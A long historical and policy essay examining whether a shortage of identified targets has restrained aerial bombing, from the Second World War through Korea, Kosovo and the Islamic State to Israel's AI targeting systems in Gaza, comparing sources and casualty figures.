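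The survey teams stressed the careful choice of targets for this reason. German officials had worried more about losing oil, steel, power or transport, on which other industries depended, than about raids on arms factories or city districts. The Allies had not always known enough to choose well. They largely left Germany's electricity network alone, partly because they believed it could make up for losses by switching power between regions. German records showed that the supply was in fact precarious throughout the war and that officials feared the enemy would notice. The Survey estimated that destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 percent of the country's generating capacity.

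More and better target files could therefore have shortened the list of places worth bombing. This gives some support to the view that better identification will make war more discriminating. But commanders would also have had to stop bombing the other places, and in 1944 they had more bombs than they could use on precise targets.

### The burning of Japanese cities

American B-29 bombers began regular raids on Japan from the Mariana Islands in November 1944. At first they attacked almost nothing but aircraft factories, from about 30,000 feet, and less than 10 percent of their bombs hit the target areas. The damage still led Japanese manufacturers to scatter their machinery in a hurry.

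On 9 March 1945 the commanders switched to night raids from around 7,000 feet, with incendiaries and orders to burn districts. The first raid destroyed 15 square miles of the most crowded part of Tokyo and, according to the Strategic Bombing Survey, killed or injured about 185,000 people. By August the Americans had aimed 104,000 tons of bombs at 66 urban areas and some 33,000 tons at aircraft plants, refineries, arsenals and other industrial targets. They had destroyed about 40 percent of the built-up area of those cities. The Survey estimated that nine months of air attack, including the two atomic bombs, killed roughly 330,000 civilians.

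American officers said they burned whole districts partly because Japanese war industry was spread through them. If families are making aircraft parts in back rooms and small workshops, each workshop may be a military target, but nobody can list and locate thousands of them, so the attacker targets the whole district instead. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the raids, described in his memoirs a drill press sticking up out of the ruins of every tiny house.

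The Survey's investigators found this partly right. The Japanese had almost eliminated production in the home by 1944, but plants with fewer than 250 workers made half of Tokyo's industrial output. Many of these plants burned, and their loss held back the production of radar and radio equipment. But analysts with enough time and information can find a factory with 200 workers and put it on a map. Most of the home workshops, which nobody could have listed, were already gone, and the small factories that remained were as much a reason to look harder for targets as to burn the district.

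The Survey called American strategic intelligence at the start of the Pacific war highly inadequate. Analysts needed several years after Pearl Harbor to collect the economic facts for an attack on Japanese industry, and large gaps remained. As a result, bombers destroyed refineries and steel mills that already had no oil or ore because of the naval blockade. The Survey concluded that Japan's economy was to a large extent "being destroyed twice over".

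With hindsight, its staff thought that the railways would have been a better target. Japan had few main lines, and these crossed vulnerable bridges. They estimated that 5,200 tons of bombs would have cut the network into five isolated zones, and that about 7,800 tons a month would have kept it cut. By July the Americans were dropping 42,700 tons a month. The bombing campaign would have been much smaller, but still hard on civilians, because the trains also carried food to the cities.

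The same passage shows that poor intelligence does not fully explain the burning of the cities. Looking back after the war, with all the information they could want, the Survey's directors still recommended combining the railway attack with burning cities at night and in bad weather, to put the greatest pressure on Japan to surrender.

Historians doubt that the workshop argument fully explains the raids. Thomas Searle, in a 2002 article on the Tokyo raid, showed from planning papers that officers counted dead and homeless workers among the benefits they expected, so civilian deaths were one of the aims and not just a result of being unable to find workshops. Michael Sherry, in *The Rise of American Air Power* (1987), puts more weight on an organisation so absorbed in the technique of destruction that the means came to matter more than the purpose. Gray adds a belief that the enemy was less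 civilised. If that belief mattered, it fits Shany and Shereshevsky's expectation that restraint fails first where hostility is deepest. The scattered workshops were real and made the raids easier to justify, but nothing suggests that a complete list of factories would have prevented them.

### Unobserved fire in South Vietnam

In South Vietnam the United States was fighting guerrillas who moved at night and lived among farmers. It had plenty of guns, aircraft and ammunition, but knew far too little about where the enemy was. One answer was harassment and interdiction fire, in which artillery crews fired at the map coordinates of places such as a trail junction, a river crossing or a patch of forest that might hide a camp, usually after dark. No observer saw a target or watched where the shells landed. The fire was meant to disturb the enemy's sleep and make him afraid to use the paths.

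Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had both worked in the Pentagon's systems analysis office, wrote in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that about 65 percent of the tonnage of bombs and shells used in Vietnam in 1966 went to places where the enemy might have been, without reliable information that he was there. If they were right, that share of the tonnage had no target in the sense used here. Their office was known for its scepticism about the military's methods, and separating a weak report from no reliable information takes judgement, so the figure may be too high. But it would have to be far too high for such fire to have been a minor part of the war.

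A second device was the free-fire zone. Artillery and air strikes normally needed the consent of a South Vietnamese official, often the province chief. In a free-fire zone, the official consented in advance to strikes anywhere in the area, on the assumption that the civilians had left and anyone still there belonged to the enemy. But many farmers had stayed, or came back to tend their fields. In terms of the model, the zone removed verification and approval as limits on each strike. The only remaining limit was the large capacity of the guns and aircraft.

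Officers who defended unobserved fire said that it kept attackers away from their bases at night, when they had no better way to do so. A commander with a few hundred men on an exposed hill would have found it hard to give up. But there was little evidence that the fire caused enemy losses, and guerrillas made mines and booby traps from shells that failed to explode. The American command cut the practice back sharply from 1968, partly to save money on ammunition. Over North Vietnam, meanwhile, political leaders in Washington were approving many targets one by one, so not knowing where the enemy was did not have the same effect everywhere in the war.

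### When a shortage of targets restrains

A shortage of identified targets can limit bombing or spread it, depending on the rule for what to do without a target. The draft Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare of 1923 included such a rule. If aircraft could not bomb a military objective away from the fighting on the ground without bombing civilians indiscriminately, they "must abstain". Under that rule, Butt's photographs would have been a reason to ground most of Bomber Command. According to Gray, no state ratified the draft, and Britain, France and the Netherlands were especially opposed to it. States did not agree on a treaty ban on area bombardment until 1977.

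Britain nevertheless followed something like the rule for a time. During the first eight months of the war, the government kept its bombers away from targets on the German mainland, and they mostly attacked ships and dropped leaflets. The crews were no better at finding factories then than in 1941, but few German civilians died as a result because the government had decided not to bomb industry at all. It did so partly for humane reasons and partly because it feared German bombers would retaliate.

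Bomber Command offers a closer comparison, because in 1942 it worked under two sets of rules. In October the Air Ministry told it to attack only military objectives in occupied countries such as France. Crews were not to attack if they doubted that they could bomb accurately and a large error would endanger a populated area. These rules did not apply to Germany, Italy or Japan. Crews with the same aircraft and navigational equipment could therefore bomb a cloud-covered town in Germany but not in France.

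A shortage of identified targets restrains a force only if the force accepts a rule against firing without one, and a government can lift that rule at any time. In January 1943 the British War Cabinet approved area attacks on the French ports that sheltered German submarines. Within weeks bombers had destroyed most of the town of Lorient, but their bombs could not break the concrete roofs of the submarine pens there.

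## What commanders did when the target list ran short: Korea, Iraq, Kosovo and the Islamic State

When Bomber Command lacked a better target, it could usually bomb a town. In several later campaigns, American commanders had orders to attack only military targets, and they ran short of them while they still had aircraft to spare. A commander in that position can stop bombing, which is the only choice sure to reduce the violence. The other choices are to bomb the same places again, add new categories of target such as power stations, accept weaker evidence that a place is military, or assign more people and machines to finding targets.

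A target list can run short because the enemy has few things worth bombing, because analysts have not found the targets that exist, or because political leaders refuse to approve the attacks. Faster target generation mainly helps in the second case.

### Korea: from factories to villages

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and American aircraft joined the war within days. The B-29 units had a list of industrial targets from the intelligence staff of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. *Limited War, Unlimited Targets* (Kim, 2012) reports that they also had some old folders, previously stored on Guam, covering 53 targets in the North.

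The Truman administration told bomber crews to attack only military targets and forbade them to burn cities. These orders protected civilians less than their wording suggested, because many of the targets were railway yards and factories in crowded towns. Air Force analysts calculated that a single bomb had a 0.7 percent chance of hitting a target 20 feet wide and 500 feet long, so crews had to drop a great many bombs. The South Korean government counted 4,250 people killed by American bombing in occupied Seoul between June and September.

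Even with such poor accuracy, the bombers soon got through the list. *Within Limits* (Thompson and Nalty, 1996) reports that in mid-September, after about a month of systematic attacks, General George Stratemeyer, commander of the American air forces in the Far East, announced that his crews had destroyed practically every strategic industrial target in North Korea. The country had so little industry that a faster search would not have found many more. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Strategic Bombing*, a few large targets remained for political reasons, including the port of Rashin, 17 miles from the Soviet border, and hydroelectric plants that also supplied Manchuria and Siberia.

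In October, as United Nations troops advanced through North Korea, most of the B-29s stood idle. On the 25th General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, sent two bomber groups home. Emmett O'Donnell, who led the bombers, told American senators the next year that there had been no more targets in Korea. But MacArthur also thought he had nearly won the war, so the lack of targets was not his only reason.

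The lull lasted eleven days. Chinese troops entered the war and defeated UN units at Unsan, and on 5 November MacArthur lengthened the target list by changing the definition of a target, although analysts had found no new factories. He declared that each village and installation in the North "now becomes a military and tactical target". Stratemeyer ordered his fighter-bombers to destroy any building that could shelter soldiers, whether or not soldiers had reached it, so that the Chinese would have no protection from the winter.

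The empty list only partly explains this decision. Kim shows that air commanders had wanted to burn North Korean cities from the start. O'Donnell proposed it at his first meeting with MacArthur, when the list was still full, and MacArthur replied that his instructions did not let him go that far yet. The Chinese attack changed MacArthur's mind, and by then towns and villages were almost the only large targets left that Washington would let him bomb.

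In August, some of the same generals had opposed bombing without known targets, though on practical grounds. On 16 August, 98 B-29s dropped 960 tons of bombs on 27 square miles beside the Naktong River, where MacArthur believed the enemy was massing. Prisoners later said that most of the troops had already crossed the river. MacArthur wanted a second raid, but Stratemeyer and two other generals persuaded him to save the bombers for known targets because blind bombing was unlikely to do any good. A practical objection like this no longer applies once commanders see a use for the bombing, as the generals did in November.

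The United States then lifted its political exemptions. President Truman let the bombers attack Rashin in August 1951. In June 1952 American aircraft bombed the hydroelectric plants and cut off most of the North's electricity. In May 1953 they breached irrigation dams, beginning with the one at Toksan, north of Pyongyang, and the flood washed away railway lines and rice fields. By then armistice talks had dragged on for almost two years, and planners were looking for remaining targets whose loss might put pressure on the other side. By the end of the war, bombing had at least half destroyed 18 of North Korea's 22 major cities.

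### Iraq, 1991: nearly a thousand strikes a day without AI

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, which gave planners five months to prepare. The Air Force's first list, from August, had 84 targets. By the eve of the war the list had grown to nearly 500, but it still had large gaps. It included only two nuclear sites, whereas UN inspectors later found about twenty. By the end of the war the list had more than 700 targets.

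These gaps did not hold the bombing down. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, which Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University directed for the Air Force, covers 41,309 strikes. Over the 43 days of the war that comes to

$\frac{41{,}309}{43} \approx 960 \text{ strikes a day}$

More than half of the strikes fell on the Iraqi army, much of which was dug into open desert. The air staff divided the area into squares about 30 miles across, called kill boxes, and pilots attacked the military equipment they found inside. Like the free-fire zones in Vietnam, kill boxes removed the need to document each target in advance, but few civilians lived in this part of the desert. The bombing killed thousands of Iraqi soldiers, and Shany and Shereshevsky would also count their deaths as a loss.

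Intelligence lagged well behind the bombing. A target comes off the list only when someone confirms that the attack worked, and these assessments were slow and often poor. Smith, in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, counts them among the war's lasting flaws, along with confused organisation and inadequate target files. Smith is an Air Force intelligence officer who argues for more investment in targeting, but Congress's auditors also found problems. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997) reports that sensors meant to identify targets performed worse than the Pentagon had claimed, or failed, at greater heights or in cloud and smoke. A planner who doesn't know whether a bridge is still standing may well bomb it again to be safe, so slow intelligence can add strikes as well as prevent them.

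The coalition reached its high strike rate with human planners, long preparation and an enemy army in the open. After the war, the Air Force abolished its separate career field for targeting officers and cut their training. This left fewer people who could find and document targets, though nobody intended it to restrain later bombing.

### Kosovo: allied vetoes and slow staff work

On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, end his forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Allied leaders expected him to give in within days, but he held out for 78. Lambeth (2001) gives the fullest account of the targeting in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study for the US Air Force.

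NATO's master file held 169 targets. For the first phase, the allies had approved 51 air-defence targets and 40 others meant as punishment. Political approval was the binding limit at this stage. *Airpower Made It Work* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1999) reported that planners had data on far more targets, but the allies could agree only on limited action. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air war, thought there were 250 to 300 sound military targets. He was allowed about 90, on the assumption that the campaign would be over in three nights.

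By the start of the second week, NATO aircraft had flown 425 strike sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) against about 100 approved targets. They flew around 50 sorties a night, compared with almost 1,000 a day over Iraq in 1991. The short target list explains only part of the difference. NATO also had far fewer aircraft, and more than half of the nightly strike sorties returned with their bombs because cloud covered the targets.

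After the first week, NATO was also developing targets too slowly. Its council gave General Wesley Clark, the alliance's supreme commander, blanket permission to attack broad classes of target, such as air defences, supplies and troops. He could now strike most military targets without asking, but his staff had too few ready. Because NATO had planned for a few days of bombing, its system for developing targets did not run smoothly until late April.

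Analysts in England gathered the intelligence, staffs in Belgium and Germany assembled target folders, and lawyers reviewed them. A board, an admiral in Naples and then Clark had to approve each target before two more staffs worked out the aim points and weapons. When officers asked Clark for targets, he reportedly told them to develop their own.

Sensitive targets still needed political approval, though accounts differ on whose. Short recalls in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved individual fixed targets. According to Lambeth, only the United States, Britain and France reviewed individual targets after the end of March, and mostly those that were politically important or close to civilians. Yet he also reports that the Dutch government, which was not one of the three, refused to let NATO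 bomb Milosevic's palace because it contained a Rembrandt painting.

The two problems also made each other worse. Smith explains that nobody had properly analysed the weak points of the Yugoslav forces before the war, so staffs struggled to show why a strike was necessary, and approval took longer. Lambeth found, however, that detailed estimates of blast and flying glass often persuaded civilian leaders to approve targets in built-up areas. The number of targets and the number of approvals are independent in the model, but in practice software that produces better target files may also make those targets easier to approve.

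### Repeated strikes and a goal of 2,000 targets

In the Kosovo war, NATO kept bombing when it ran short of targets. By the end of the first month, up to 80 percent of its strikes were on fixed targets it had already hit. Some of the repetition made sense, because the Serbs could repair air-defence sites within a day and large sites had several aim points. Lambeth mainly blames the small number of approved targets, the slow approval process and Clark's wish to keep bombing. Aircrews complained that they were risking their lives to "turn bricks into powder".

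Similarly, Short said that if aircraft sent to find tanks in Kosovo itself found none, they went on to a "dump target", perhaps a barracks that the enemy had left two weeks before. A count of strikes would include these attacks, but bombing an empty building or a heap of rubble probably kills few people. Repeated strikes kept up the pace of the bombing but added little to the harm or to the pressure on Milosevic.

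NATO was already widening its target categories in April and went much further after a summit in Washington late that month. Aircraft and missiles hit bridges, refineries, factories, the electricity grid, state television and the offices of Milosevic's party. Bombing one factory that made cars, trucks and munitions put 15,000 people out of work. NATO made these attacks mainly because television pictures of Kosovo's refugees had hardened public opinion and the allied leaders had decided that they had to win. The shortage of other targets also made the attacks more attractive.

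Clark pressed his staff for 5,000 potential targets. They convinced him that Serbia did not contain that many legitimate aim points, so he asked for 2,000, a goal some planners mocked as "T2K". He later said he wanted a number large enough to end the daily argument over how many targets the allies had approved. By June the master file had grown to more than 976 targets, though many never received approval.

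The defence analyst William Arkin, whom Lambeth cites, thought planners chose many of these targets meticulously but with little military justification. Sometimes they chose a target mainly because it stood well away from houses. A strike on such a target may pass every check on civilian harm and still achieve nothing.

It is unclear whether the slow start saved lives. Critics of the campaign put the number of civilians killed by NATO's bombs at 500 or more, a low figure for some 23,000 bombs and missiles. Short believed that heavy attacks on Belgrade from the beginning would have ended the war sooner. While NATO bombed empty barracks, Serb forces drove most of Kosovo's 1.8 million Albanians from their homes. But faster targeting might not have protected the Albanians. The CIA had warned that Milosevic might respond to bombing this way, and the US Air Force's chief of staff said that air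 strikes alone could not have stopped door-to-door killings.

### The Chinese embassy as an error in target generation

On 7 May an American B-2 bomber dropped three satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing four people and sending 26 to hospital. The bombs landed where the crew had aimed them. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

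CIA staff had the correct street address for the agency they meant to target, but they picked the wrong building when they matched the address to overhead images. The agency was a block away. Their 1992 map, updated in 1997, did not show that the embassy had moved to the site in 1996. Planners kept a no-strike list, but nobody connected this building with the embassy. A CIA analyst who knew the intended target raised questions and got no answer. Staff at the American military's European headquarters also had doubts, but these never reached senior officers.

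The mistake happened during identification, at the start of the targeting cycle, and most later steps could not correct it. Measuring the exact position of an aim point does not reveal who is inside the building. In 1991 American planners had likewise attacked a bunker in Baghdad without knowing that families slept there, and killed more than a hundred women and children.

Lambeth attributes the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in considerable part to the pressure for 2,000 targets. The CIA office that proposed the target had no particular knowledge of Yugoslavia or of targeting, and this was the agency's first nomination of the war. Others blamed a 1996 reorganisation, after which many experienced image analysts resigned. The explanations are compatible, because a quota brings in inexperienced people and a shortage of experts leaves fewer colleagues to catch their mistakes. Many people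 in China believe the attack was deliberate, but Lambeth does not, partly because Washington could hardly have kept such a plan secret and partly because the diplomatic damage far outweighed any military gain.

The error restrained NATO more than its vetting process had. Political leaders halted all bombing of targets in Belgrade for two weeks.

### The Islamic State: strict rules and thin intelligence

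When the Islamic State declared a caliphate across parts of Iraq and Syria in June 2014, the United States had no plan for a war against it and no validated targets. According to Smith, American aircraft flew 949 combat sorties in the first three weeks of strikes and released weapons on only 100 of them.

Officers openly asked for more targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Otto*, Lieutenant General Bob Otto, the Air Force's head of intelligence, said the coalition fighting the Islamic State had enough aircraft to strike more often but could not find enough targets that met the rules of engagement. The rules were strict because commanders feared that civilian deaths would increase support for the Islamic State. Even after a lawful strike, Otto said, "we might kill three and create 10 terrorists". The United States also had fewer trusted people on the ground than in its earlier wars in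 Iraq and Afghanistan.

The rules and the lack of informants reinforced each other. Suppose a drone crew sees armed men enter a house in Mosul. A trusted informant might tell them within an hour who the men are and whether a family lives upstairs. Without an informant, the crew may have to watch the house for days to learn enough to satisfy the rules. Either looser rules or better intelligence would allow an earlier strike. So the restraint was partly deliberate and partly incidental, and we cannot say how many attacks each part prevented.

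The US government's desire to fight with little risk and leave the ground war to local forces also held the campaign back. General Mark Welsh, the former Air Force chief of staff, blamed the slow start on two decades of staff cuts. But much of the necessary capacity already existed. Lieutenant General Charles Q. Brown took over the American air command for the region in June 2015 and called its process for planned targets "broken". Four months later, coalition aircraft were systematically bombing the Islamic State's oil business, and they later attacked its stores of cash. Analysts in the United States did much of the work once Brown made it a priority. Smith concludes that the process may have been underused rather than broken.

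The bombing then increased, though several things had changed at once. The air command counted about 6,300 weapons released by coalition aircraft in the last five months of 2014, 28,700 in 2015, 30,700 in 2016 and 39,600 in 2017, a rise from roughly 1,300 a month to 3,300. USA Today reported in April 2016 that commanders in the region could now approve more strikes that put civilians at risk, with up to ten expected deaths permitted in some areas. In December 2016 the coalition let more officers near the front call in strikes. Local forces were also fighting their way into Mosul and later Raqqa, where they needed constant air support.

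Better work on planned targets probably explains little of this increase. Smith reports that 85 percent of the strikes in the campaign were on targets that turned up during operations, and the yearly total rose by only 7 percent between 2015 and 2016. Brown's reform may have affected the coalition's choice of targets more than the amount of bombing.

### How long the restraint lasted

| Campaign | Targets on file | What held strikes down | What commanders did | What happened to the bombing |
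|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | 53 old folders and a short industrial list | Few factories left | Stood bombers down, then added villages, power plants and dams | Became far more destructive |
| Iraq, 1991 | 84, then nearly 500 | Rarely a lack of targets | Prepared for five months and let pilots search set areas | Stayed near 960 strikes a day |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 169, then more than 976 | Allied approval, slow staff work and cloud | Repeated strikes, widened categories and set a quota | Grew from about 50 strike sorties a night |
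| Islamic State, from 2014 | None | Strict rules, thin intelligence and caution in Washington | Held back, then reassigned analysts and loosened rules | Monthly weapon releases more than doubled |

The first year of the campaign against the Islamic State is the best evidence for incidental restraint. Aircraft returned without dropping their bombs and officers asked for more targets, but the coalition did not respond by treating whole towns as military targets. Korea in October 1950 is also an example, but a brief one. In Kosovo, the early restraint was mostly deliberate, because allied governments refused to approve targets that planners had already found. Iraq in 1991 offers almost no support, because pilots without a listed target could attack the Iraqi army.

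A shortage of targets did not limit the bombing for long in any of these campaigns. It did so for eleven days in Korea, some weeks in Kosovo, and about a year against the Islamic State. Commanders treated the shortage as a problem to fix, and they usually fixed it. In Kosovo, allied leaders used the delay to agree on heavier bombing.

Smith examined six American air campaigns between 1995 and 2018 and found that commanders in all of them complained of too few worthwhile targets for planned attacks. This was true even of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for which planners had identified 4,000 potential targets after watching the country for more than a decade. Part of the shortage therefore arises because the enemy hides what he can and has a limited number of valuable assets, such as power stations, which software cannot increase.

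AI can, however, find far more small targets, such as vehicles, weapons stores and individual fighters. Human staffs could already do this quickly when an enemy army was in the field. In 2003 a team of 25 people developed more than 3,000 targets of opportunity in three weeks, or over 140 a day, though with much thinner files than a planned strike would need. The human staff in Shereshevsky's example produces a hundred targets a year. The work is much slower when fighters live among civilians and the rules require a careful file on each fighter. Israel, which had run short of targets in Gaza, turned to software for that task.

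## Israel's move from too few targets to mass production in Gaza

The Israeli air force ran out of targets in more than one war, and in 2019 the army set up a special unit to stop this happening again. Israel's record is therefore the closest thing to a before-and-after test of whether slow targeting limits violence. The test is seriously flawed because Israel changed its war aims and its rules in October 2023, just as it began using the new system on a large scale.

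### Wars that outlasted the target list

In the summer of 2006, Israel fought Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, for 34 days with a small target bank. By 2022, when The Jerusalem Post described the army's plans for another war in the north, the bank for that front held 20 times as many good targets as in 2006. The whole bank numbered in the thousands by then, so Israel probably began the 2006 war with a few hundred good targets at most.

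After that war, General Gadi Eizenkot developed what became known as the Dahiya doctrine for fighting guerrillas. It called for overwhelming force against civilian and government infrastructure to make the population press the guerrillas to stop, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023). The magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. An air force that follows such a doctrine can keep bombing when it has no rocket launchers left to hit.

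Officers told the magazine that when Israel attacked 100 to 200 targets a day in Gaza, it had none of military value left on its list after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. The 2014 war went on for another month. Israel attacked between 5,266 and 6,231 targets over the whole of that war. Even if the air force hit 200 on each of the first 21 days, or 4,200 in all, Israel attacked at least a thousand more after that.

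Israel widened its categories of target during that war, much as NATO had done over Serbia. In the last four days it bombed four tall buildings, which the army calls "power targets", and officials said they wanted to show people in Gaza that nothing was immune any longer. The army also began to bomb the family homes of suspected fighters systematically, which killed 606 people. It did all this five years before it had an AI targeting unit.

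### The targeting directorate

The army founded its targeting directorate in March 2019. Noah Sylvia explains in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* that the unit was supposed to build a large target bank before a war, so that the air force would not use it up in the first few weeks, and to keep finding targets during the fighting. The Jerusalem Post reported after visiting the unit in 2023 that the supply had fallen quickly in earlier Gaza wars, partly because the air force hit the best targets first and partly because Hamas moved people and weapons out of their known hiding places.

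Israel already had plenty of raw intelligence, but the army had too few people to turn it into target files. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the army from 2019 to January 2023, said in a speech reported in JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'* (2022) that the unit had needed almost no new sensors and had connected the existing ones to AI.

Better organisation accounts for some of the improvement. Targeting staff had worked in many places and sometimes withheld information from each other. When they found something, they might phone the air force, where someone wrote it down by hand and typed it into another system. The directorate put 200 trained people in one place and sent most information electronically. According to The Jerusalem Post, AI alone would not have come close to the same results.

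Because each file took less work to produce, the army could also look for lower-ranking fighters. Before 2019, the newspaper explained, nobody would have followed up an informant's tip that a low-ranking fighter could be found near a small green and orange wall, because the few analysts available were looking for senior commanders. By 2023, the army could search for the wall without giving up any other search.

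### The Gospel and Lavender in the army's account

The directorate's best-known system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), deals with buildings and other physical objects, while Lavender deals with people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe both in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026.

In this account, the Gospel compares many data sets and suggests objects that may be connected to an armed group. An analyst examines the sources behind each suggestion, adds other relevant intelligence, and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then weighs the expected harm to civilians from each strike before deciding whether to order it.

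The army says Lavender is only a database that organises what the army already knows about members of armed groups. It says the database is not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and that appearing in it cannot be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. The IDF calls it "completely false" that either system selects targets autonomously or that the army uses them to break international law. It argues that the systems reduce mistakes by giving analysts all the relevant information.

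Before these allegations appeared, the army and its former commander had made stronger claims about the Gospel. On 2 November 2023 the army's spokesman said that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and earlier that year Kochavi had described a machine that produced 100 targets in one day. The army now says that its tools cannot generate targets on their own. Both descriptions can be true if the machine's output includes the analysts' work, but then the analysts must have worked as fast as the machine.

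### The officers' account

The intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine describe the same formal steps but much less human work. They said the Gospel automatically recommended attacks on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived. Senior leaders go into the tunnels when a war begins, so the homes it found belonged mostly to junior members. One officer in the directorate said his colleagues followed a checklist, had no time to examine any target in depth, and expected their superiors to judge them by how many targets they produced.

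Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported accounts from six officers who had used AI in this way during the war. They said the Lavender program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters, and that for the first weeks the army relied on it almost completely. Officers did not have to look at the underlying intelligence, and one spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home, where he was easiest to find.

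Human Rights Watch (2024) tried to work out how Lavender scores people, using a talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and a book by the unit's commander. The method probably works like this:

1. Analysts give the software a list of people they already believe to be members of an armed group.
2. The software compares them with the rest of the population, whom nobody has labelled, and learns which characteristics are more common among the suspects. The book mentions belonging to a chat group with a known member, and changing phones or addresses often.
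3. It gives every person a score.
4. Officers choose the score above which a person counts as a suspected fighter.

With this method, officers can increase the number of suspects by lowering the required score, without learning anything new about anyone. The method also makes mistakes hard to measure, because the software has no list of people whom analysts have checked and cleared. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), an after-action report on the 2021 fighting similarly found that the army had not kept records of the candidates its analysts rejected, so its AI had learned only from accepted targets.

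Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent. If that applies to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. Even this rate would be hard to achieve in a mostly civilian population. Suppose the software scores a million people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. It correctly marks 27,000 of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 percent of everyone else, or 9,700 people. More than a quarter of the people it marks are civilians. To bring that share down to 10 percent, the software would have to wrongly mark no more than about 3 in every thousand civilians.

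### How far to believe each account

The officers are anonymous, and nobody outside the army has examined the software. Andersin, a lawyer at Leiden University, notes in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025) that Lavender's exact inputs are unknown and the reports are hard to verify. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army had a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?", but could not document when or where the army used any of these systems.

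Sylvia at first doubted that any army would trust software to create complete targets, and thought the Gospel probably only pointed analysts to patterns. Nearly nine months into the war, he wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the reports on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, though he still called their facts contentious. He thought the number of targets Israel had struck made it more likely that people were not analysing each one thoroughly.

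Despite the army's denials, the IDF and the officers both say that the software suggests targets, an analyst accepts or rejects them, and a commander approves the strike. They disagree about whether the analyst did any real checking. The IDF mostly responds by describing its rules, but even a strict rule would not disprove the officers' account of what they did.

### Why the production figures differ

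Israeli officials have given several figures for the increase in targets, and journalists often quote the most dramatic one.

| Figure | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a year, then 100 a day | Kochavi, 2023, on Gaza | New targets: a slow period in the past against the 2021 war |
| A year's targets in a month or two | Kochavi, November 2022 | Targets identified, depending on the front |
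| 10 in ten days, then about 100 | The Jerusalem Post, 2023 | Targets found and approved in routine work |
| 150 a day | Ynetnews, early November 2023 | Targets the directorate produced in wartime |
| Over 12,000 | Ynetnews, early November 2023 | Targets struck, according to the article |
| 15,000 | Israeli army, 10 November 2023 | Targets attacked in 35 days |

Kochavi's first comparison implies a 730-fold increase, his second a 6- to 12-fold increase, and the Jerusalem Post's figures a 10-fold increase. Most of the difference probably comes from the periods compared. An army finds more targets during a war, when the enemy fires rockets and moves about, so a quiet year is a poor baseline for a day of fighting.

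The figure of 50 a year also cannot account for all the targets that human analysts used to supply, since at that rate they would have needed about a century to find the 5,266 that Israel attacked in 2014. Kochavi said only that the army had at times created 50 a year in Gaza. The tenfold increase in routine work is a better measure of what the directorate changed.

His figure of 100 a day in 2021 is puzzling too, because other officers say the air force ran out of worthwhile targets in that war. OPB cites press reports that attribute only about 200 targets in the whole conflict to AI. The machine may have run for just a couple of days, or produced targets that the air force did not think worth hitting. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2022 that the army regarded its bank of Gaza targets as very problematic, because the available targets were of lower quality.

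The wartime figures are also inconsistent. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reported that the directorate began the war with several thousand targets in Gaza, had since tripled its list, and was adding 150 a day. The headline describes the 12,000 targets as "identified", but the text reports that the directorate struck them. At 150 a day, about 26 days of war would have added 3,900 targets. If those additions tripled the list, it grew from about 1,950 to about 5,850, less than half the number reported struck.

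Some of the other strikes may have been repeat attacks. Others were probably on targets that troops or aircraft found during the fighting, since Sylvia reports that the army apparently shifted to such strikes as it used up its prepared list. None of these figures shows how many of the places Israel struck had been suggested by the Gospel or Lavender.

### Three wars compared

The numbers of targets attacked come from +972 Magazine, which used army statements for the last war. The death counts come from the United Nations and include fighters. The latest count relied on health officials in the Hamas-run government and missed many bodies under the rubble.

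| | 2014 | 2021 | 7 October to 10 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked | 5,266 to 6,231 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Days | 51 | 11 | 35 |
| Targets per day | 103 to 122 | 136 | 429 |
| Palestinians killed | about 2,250 | about 260 | about 11,100 |
| Killed per day | 44 | 24 | 317 |
| Killed per 100 targets | 36 to 43 | 17 | 74 |

Israel attacked about 155 targets a day in 2008 and 188 a day in 2012, but kept up neither rate for more than about three weeks. In 2023 it sustained more than twice the 2012 rate for five weeks.

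Between 2014 and 2023, deaths per day rose about sevenfold. Targets per day rose by a factor of 3.5 to 4 and deaths per target roughly doubled, so the greater number of targets accounts for the larger part of the increase. Between 2021 and 2023, however, the rise in deaths per target was the larger factor: targets per day rose about threefold, while deaths per target rose more than fourfold. The army already had its directorate and an early version of the Gospel in 2021, so something other than the arrival of the technology must explain much of the change between those two wars.

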